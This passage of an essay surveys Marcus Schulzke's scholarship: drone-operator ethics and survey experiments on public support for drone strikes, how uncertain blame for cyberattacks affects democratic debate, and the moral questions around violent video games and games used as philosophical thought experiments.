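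He therefore wanted ethics for the operators of uncrewed weapons to rely more on rules. Rebera and Wood reconstruct his reasons in *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025). Rules make conduct more uniform, and superiors can check whether an operator followed them without assessing the operator's character. It would be unfair to expect a frightened infantryman to apply a long and demanding set of rules, but remote operators can rest between shifts and can usually delay a decision without danger to themselves. For example, an operator who could watch the car at Schulzke's checkpoint for an hour might not face a dilemma.

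Rebera and Wood agree that armies can hold safe operators to a higher standard, but they reject the move from virtues to rules. They argue that a virtuous person sees what to do in easy cases as quickly as a rule-follower does, and that the rule needs interpreting in hard cases, which takes judgement and good character. They also point out that many drone pilots are not safe. Ukrainian pilots, for example, often work close to the front and are in almost constant danger.

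Rebera and Wood's main example is the surrender of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee whom Ukrainian drones chased through his trenches in 2023. Anitin raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The Ukrainians suspected a trick but hesitated to strike, and after a short discussion their officers ordered them to take him prisoner. The pilot who had first made contact felt sorry for him. Rebera and Wood treat this as evidence that mercy survives in remote warfare. It is, but it is weaker evidence against rules, because the laws of war also forbid killing an enemy who has surrendered and the decision came as an order.

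Olsthoorn has a better example, from Peter Lee's research on British drone crews. An acting sergeant, on her first day supervising a Reaper crew, was told that the object on the back of a Taliban target's motorbike was a parcel. She insisted, against everyone else present, that it was a child, and she was right. A rule against endangering children would not have helped a crew who believed they were looking at a parcel, because someone first had to be willing to make herself unpopular by disagreeing. Schulzke can accept this, since he wanted to give rules more weight without abolishing character training, but the case suggests that an army should be slow to cut that training for drone crews.

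### Why cheaper force might mean more force

Well-trained operators cannot stop their government from starting an unjust war. In their book, Walsh and Schulzke study American public opinion to try to answer Archambault's question of whether drones encourage governments to start such wars.

Walsh and Schulzke begin with two properties of drones. Selectivity is the ability to identify and strike a well-defined target while minimising harm to nearby civilians. Pilot invulnerability is the ability to attack without endangering the weapon's operators. With earlier weapons, militaries usually had to choose between the two, because a bomber crew that flies lower can aim better but is easier to shoot down. With drones they can have both, and an enemy could destroy the entire American drone fleet without killing a pilot.

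Two incidents in Bosnia in 1995 suggest why this might matter politically. The American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down and evaded capture for six days, and the search and rescue became a major news story. Later that summer the United States lost a Predator drone there, and few people noticed.

The scholars John Kaag and Sarah Kreps describe the danger as a moral hazard, which arises when people take greater risks because somebody else will bear the losses if they fail. If no American soldiers can die, the American public may support wars that are unnecessary or likely to fail, and foreign civilians will suffer the consequences. The military analyst Peter Singer fears that politicians who don't have to write condolence letters will take decisions about war less seriously.

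However, making force easier to use is not always bad. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu welcome it for humanitarian intervention, because states are reluctant to risk their soldiers' lives to save foreigners. The moral hazard argument therefore holds only if drones increase support for the wrong wars, as well as for war in general.

### How much drones change public support

Walsh and Schulzke tested these ideas with survey experiments, in which they randomly assigned people to read different versions of a story. In the main experiment on casualties, everyone read that al Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and that the United States planned to attack them. The attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, depending on the version. Respondents then rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". Walsh and Schulzke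 ran the experiment twice, about a month apart, once with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults from the polling firm YouGov and once with 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market whose users are younger and more liberal than the public.

Drones received slightly more support than paratroopers. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the attack the strongest support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and party. For example, if half the people who read about drones gave the strongest support, about 42 percent of those who read about paratroopers would do so. Without adjustment, the difference in this sample was smaller and only marginally significant. In the online sample, the odds were 35 to 37 percent lower for paratroopers, depending on the adjustments. Neither sample showed a significant difference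 between drones and crewed aircraft.

Respondents expected more military casualties from a ground attack, but they thought the chances of success and of civilian deaths were about the same whatever the weapon. Walsh and Schulzke infer that people preferred drones because drones protect soldiers. The drone version of the story weakens this inference because it stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

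Another experiment, which avoided the problem, asked YouGov respondents to choose between pairs of attacks that varied at random in weapon, target, objective, chance of success and risk to civilians. The descriptions did not mention military casualties, but respondents, Democrats and Republicans alike, still preferred drones to ground troops. The type of weapon affected their choices less than a high risk to civilians or a good chance of success did.

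The lack of a difference between drones and crewed aircraft matters to the moral debate. American pilots already face little danger from insurgents, who have few weapons that can reach them, so removing the pilot hardly changes how politically difficult it is to order an air strike. If it is a problem that force is politically easy to use, the problem comes from fighting much weaker enemies and would remain without drones.

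Walsh and Schulzke tested moral hazard more directly with another group of online respondents. They varied the type of attack and whether the conflict could be resolved peacefully. If drones create a moral hazard, people should be more willing to support an unnecessary attack if drones carry it out. They found roughly equal support for drones, crewed aircraft and ground forces, whatever the alternatives. Respondents also did not think drones were more likely to succeed. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that critics overstate the danger, at least with regard to the public's attitude to risk.

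In a further experiment, however, drone attacks attracted more support than other kinds of attack for objectives ranging from counterterrorism to humanitarian intervention. Walsh and Schulzke accepted that drones could, at the margin, enable leaders to fight more wars of more types. These could include the interventions Beauchamp and Savulescu hope for, but also less worthy ones.

Drones may also make the public less forgiving of civilian deaths. Walsh and Schulzke led some online respondents to expect few civilian deaths from a strike and others to expect a higher risk, then described the same outcome to both groups. Those who had expected few deaths felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims' families, and were less satisfied with the result. The effect was weaker when the strike came from a crewed aircraft. In a second experiment, support fell when an attack endangered civilians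 unnecessarily, and fell further when respondents learned that the attack broke international law. Support still fell when the target directly threatened the United States.

These reactions could restrain a government that has promised precision if the public finds out who died. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that civilians made up between 11 and 39 percent of those killed by American drones in Pakistan. Such a wide range makes it easier for officials to claim that a campaign has gone well.

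In their concluding chapter, Walsh and Schulzke discuss what their experiments imply for the ethics of force. They warn that drones may tempt leaders to ignore just war theory in pursuit of quick, easy successes, and they present their results as evidence of how much the American public values avoiding military casualties.

### When the weather chooses the weapon

Walsh later questioned the finding that drones increase support. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (*Journal of Experimental Political Science*, 2020), McDonald and Walsh argued that the earlier experiments may have overstated the effect because leaders do not choose weapons at random. For example, they may prefer drones where ground troops would be in unusual danger. Someone who reads that the president is sending drones may therefore imagine a different enemy or kind of conflict from someone who reads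 about paratroopers. Any difference in their support could come from what they imagine rather than from the weapon.

McDonald and Walsh ran three new experiments in which respondents learned that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops. The weather has nothing to do with the enemy or the importance of the mission, so respondents told about drones had less reason to picture a different conflict from those told about ground troops. Support for military action no longer differed between the two groups.

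This result fits poorly with the theory that people favour drones because drones protect soldiers. Troops sent into battle because of bad weather can still die, so a public that cared mainly about their safety should still have preferred drones. It seems more likely that part of the original effect came from assumptions about the conflict. Finding no difference does not prove that none exists, but even the original effect was modest.

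### From public opinion to decisions about war

Schulzke had little evidence when he rejected the argument that drones encourage war. The experiments lend his moral case some support, because Americans do not seem much more willing to attack when the weapon is a drone.

But leaders may order strikes without ever consulting citizens. Respondents in the experiments read about a planned attack in a news story, whereas the American campaign in Pakistan began in secret. Its first strike, in June 2004, killed the Taliban leader Nek Mohammed and two young boys. Pakistan's government initially claimed responsibility, and Americans could hardly object to a strike they did not know their government had carried out.

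Leaders also act on what they believe about the public, and several of the studies that Walsh and Schulzke review found that officials overestimate how strongly Americans react to military casualties. A president who expects a backlash over dead soldiers will find drones tempting even if the backlash would never come, and researchers cannot detect that temptation by surveying citizens. Comparing how often similar governments use force with and without drones would provide better evidence, although governments that expect to use force are also more likely to buy drones.

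The experiments provide even less evidence about Schulzke's claim that drones can spare civilians. That depends on what happens in actual strikes, and researchers cannot settle it until governments publish the honest casualty figures he asked for.

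## Cyberattacks and video games

After a cyberattack, the public may wait months to learn who was responsible, and sometimes cannot be sure there was an attack at all. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* (Schulzke, 2018) examines how this uncertainty affects democratic debate.

### Blame for cyberattacks

Most researchers had treated attribution, or establishing who carried out a cyberattack, as a technical problem for security professionals and for politicians deciding how to respond. Schulzke was more concerned with ordinary citizens, who have to judge their government's response with much less information.

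Finding the person who carried out a cyberattack may not reveal who was behind it. In 2007, attackers flooded Estonia's internet infrastructure with traffic. Estonians first blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Estonia later fined one of its own citizens, an ethnic Russian, but the fine did not show whether he had acted for a government. Somebody chose to launch the attack and is responsible for it even if nobody ever finds out who, so this is not the kind of responsibility gap Sparrow feared with autonomous weapons.

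Schulzke draws on psychological research showing that people dislike ambiguity when they face an unexpected threat. Investigators need time to confidently attribute an attack, and by then many people have settled on an explanation. As Egloff explains in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, Schulzke expects the first official accounts to be very influential because journalists have few other facts to report. Victims add to the problem by hiding attacks, as Uber did with a breach that exposed data on 57 million users and drivers. People also tend to blame whoever they already regard as an enemy, so an unsolved attack can deepen existing hostility.

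One case Schulzke cites fits this well. In April 2015, hackers knocked the French network TV5Monde off the air and took over its website and Facebook page. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate and posted what they claimed were the identity cards of French soldiers fighting Islamic State. The BBC reported that Islamic State hackers were responsible. Graham Cluley's *TV5Monde attack proves hacking attribution is very difficult* recounts that the BBC soon reported that the hackers might have been based in Russia. Whoever the hackers were, they had presented the attack as the work of a group that French viewers would readily blame.

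The familiar enemy is sometimes guilty, as in the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. The US government blamed North Korea, and several journalists and security experts called the evidence weak. One of those experts, Bruce Schneier, later wrote in *Good Article on the Sony Attack* (2015) that he had come to believe North Korea did it. The doubters had good reason to want more evidence, but habitually distrusting the obvious answer would have misled them here.

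Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and two co-authors later tested part of Schulzke's argument. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), they asked 2,025 Americans about hypothetical attacks and varied how certain the attribution was. Respondents supported retaliation less when the attribution was less certain, which suggests the public is more cautious than Schulzke feared. But they gave rival countries less benefit of the doubt than allies, much as he had predicted.

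Schulzke expects the damage to grow over time. An official account of a cyberattack usually describes a small group acting in secret, and the government often withholds its evidence. Conspiracy theories take the same form, so citizens have trouble telling a sound account from a paranoid one. They may not even know whether an attack took place. In 2016, for example, Iran investigated whether cyberattacks had caused a series of accidents in its oil industry. Voters also struggle to hold anyone accountable, because the facts emerge slowly and many bodies share responsibility for cybersecurity.

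Schulzke advises politicians and journalists not to rush to name a culprit, however obvious the answer seems, and thinks the public should learn to expect a delay. Egloff agrees but points out that people keep arguing over who was responsible after a government has named someone. Intelligence agencies hold back evidence to protect their sources, which makes it easy for the attackers and others to dispute the charge. Schulzke's advice therefore has a weakness, since a government that waits lets the attackers tell their story first. Egloff wants universities to investigate attacks independently, which would help because a government's critics have little reason to trust evidence they cannot see.

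### Games about war

Most citizens have no first-hand knowledge of war either, and many spend hours playing games about it. In *Video Games and the Simulation of International Conflict*, an essay for E-IR, Schulzke (2014) complained that political scientists paid little attention to games, even though the *Call of Duty* series alone had sold around 188 million copies. Unlike a film, a war game makes the audience join one side and fight for its victory. Schulzke concentrated on how the games present war. He did not claim to know how taking part changes players, because they differ so much and there was little evidence.

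Some armed forces make their own video games. The US Army released *America's Army* in 2002, and more than 13 million people had played it by 2013. Players go through simulated basic training, learn the Army's values and have to follow its rules of engagement. Hezbollah's *Special Force* games cast the player as one of its fighters against Israel and present the group's version of real battles.

Commercial games also distort events they claim to recreate. In *Kuma\War*, players on the raid that killed Osama bin Laden find him armed with an assault rifle. In games about invented wars, the threat is often so extreme that torture or killing civilians seems necessary. Schulzke notes that this implies moral and legal limits on force can be dropped in a crisis.

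Yet Schulzke found criticism of war even in games that seem to glorify it. In *Call of Duty: Black Ops II*, a hacker captures America's autonomous drones and uses them to destroy Los Angeles. He concluded that war games can support several political readings, and that scholars miss much if they look only for distortion and glorification.

He developed this view in *Military Videogames and the Future of Ideological Warfare* (2017), where he objected to treating these games simply as propaganda that hides the truth about war. He regards an ideology as a map that people use to make sense of politics. In a game, an armed group can build a world that matches its map. A player who shoots a civilian in *America's Army* loses honour points and goes to a virtual prison. This is good evidence of how the Army wants people to see it, but not of how the American military treats real cases, given that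 the military punished nobody for the Kabul strike. Schulzke also looks for contradictions within such games. *America's Army* gives players enormous firepower and then penalises them for misdirecting it, and he takes the penalties as a tacit admission that soldiers will hit the wrong people.

Players can also turn a game against its makers. The artist Joseph DeLappe joined matches in *America's Army* and typed the names of soldiers killed in Iraq. Islamic State used footage from the crime game *Grand Theft Auto* in its recruiting videos.

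These examples show that other readings are possible, but not that they are common. DeLappe was one protester among millions of players. The Army has described the game as one of its most cost-effective recruitment tools. It has an interest in praising its own project, but if this description is roughly right, many players took the game much as its makers intended.

### Whether violent games do harm

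In "Defending the morality of violent video games" (2010), Schulzke had already answered the cruder charge that violent games teach players to use weapons or directly cause them to commit violence. Critics pointed to murderers who had played such games, including the killers at Columbine High School. Schulzke replied that the investigators, who had the training and access to judge, explained these crimes in other ways. He also doubted that anyone could draw a lasting line between violent games and others, since people in the early 1980s had considered *Pac-Man* violent.

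Individual murders are weak evidence for either side, because a game could slightly raise the risk of violence without anyone being able to trace a particular murder to it. Some laboratory experiments have found more aggressive thoughts in people who had just played a violent game, but having such thoughts is very different from committing an assault.

He went on to argue that Kantian, Aristotelian and utilitarian ethics can all accommodate violent games. A virtual murder is not a real one, but an Aristotelian can still treat choices between good and evil in a game as practice that helps to form good character. If so, bad choices in a game might also damage a player's character, which could weaken this part of his defence.

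*Playing for fun training for war*, which Sparrow co-wrote, raises a similar difficulty. Armies use games for training, so either they are wrong about what games can do, or some games affect how players behave. A possible reply is that a game can teach soldiers to spot an ambush without making anyone more inclined to kill. In an essay on player agency, Schulzke rejected both the idea that games determine what players think and the idea that games cannot affect them at all.

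Researchers still disagree about the effects of violent video games, which Andersson and Milam (2023) describe in *Violent video games* as a source of "serious and continuing controversy". Some philosophers have turned to objections that do not depend on how that disagreement is resolved. *Value, violence, and the ethics of gaming* (2017) rejects the claim that violence in games contaminates real life, but defends judging a game by the values it cultivates.

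### Games as thought experiments

Schulzke also thought that games could be useful to philosophers. A thought experiment is an imagined case used to explain, support or challenge a theory. In *Simulating Philosophy*, Schulzke (2013) argued that many games can serve as thought experiments, although their designers rarely intend it, and that players can carry out the experiments as well as imagine them.

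He starts his comparison with a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone must kill one person or let twenty die. A utilitarian reader can quickly answer that the one should die, without considering how the killing would affect the killer. In a game, players make the choice themselves and experience a mild version of the consequences. In *BioShock*, they can rescue girls called Little Sisters or harvest their bodies for a substance that buys new powers, so doing the right thing means giving something up. Games can also include luck, which affects how people judge actions but which written cases usually leave out. A designer could also recreate Schulzke's checkpoint.

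*Spec Ops: The Line* is the example closest to Schulzke's work on war. In the game, American soldiers have occupied Dubai to keep order during a natural disaster. They mean well but lose control of the city and impose martial law. The player leads a small unit sent to help them and ends up fighting sometimes with and sometimes against both the soldiers and the insurgents. Because the main character barely understands who holds power in the city, he kills civilians by accident, destroys the water supply and is traumatised.

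Philosophers who debate humanitarian intervention usually ask whether a state has good enough reasons to intervene. Schulzke reads the game as a challenge to that approach, because its disaster results from many mistakes, each small and understandable. A written case would probably leave out most of these mistakes. He adds that a simulation cannot provide evidence that real interventions tend to end badly.

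That concession limits what players can learn when they "run" the experiment. The intervention in *Spec Ops* fails because the writers decided it would, and a different studio could have written a success. Playing the game can remind a philosopher of something the theory ignores, such as soldiers doing jobs they never trained for, but it cannot show how much that matters.

*BioShock* is a better example of the advantage of playing a thought experiment over reading one. The player works through a fixed series of tasks while feeling free to choose how to complete them, then discovers near the end that the character was under mind control. The game gives the player an illusion of freedom that a written thought experiment could describe but not produce. The player's own experience is then evidence that feeling free does not prove that one is free, though it does not show that real people lack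 free will.

Games are also somewhat less clear than written cases, which leave out detail so that readers can see what their judgement depends on. Schulzke accepts that players may become too attached to a character to judge fairly, that many philosophical problems don't appear in any game, and that building a game for the purpose is usually too expensive. He suggests using games and written cases together.

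The game scholar Miguel Sicart objected that moral choices in games are too crude to teach anyone much, because players usually pick from two or three options that the designers have labelled good or evil. Schulzke agreed about some games but thought the *Fallout* series offered much more freedom. He also pointed out that a game can raise a problem that the player doesn't have to solve. For example, players of *Fallout 3* meet a robot programmed to imitate Thomas Jefferson so thoroughly that it believes it is him.

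Schulzke's book *Simulating Good and Evil* (2020) combines his defence of violent games with this interest in moral experiment. He argues that the panic over violent games is misguided because simulated acts harm nobody, but that games matter morally because players face decisions that would be serious in real life. Players can try out different ways of reasoning about these decisions without doing anything wrong. He also argues that offensive content is not necessarily immoral, and he would assess it with the theories people already use to judge political ideologies and offensive speech.

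Andersson and Milam also reject the usual objections to violent games, but they argue that making or playing a game can be wrong if it expresses or encourages objectionable attitudes, regardless of how violent the game is. Suppose a game rewards players for hunting down members of an ethnic minority. Schulzke could condemn its message as he would a racist pamphlet. He would find it harder to criticise someone who enjoys the game alone and never harms anyone, whereas Andersson and Milam could say the enjoyment itself expresses contempt for real people.
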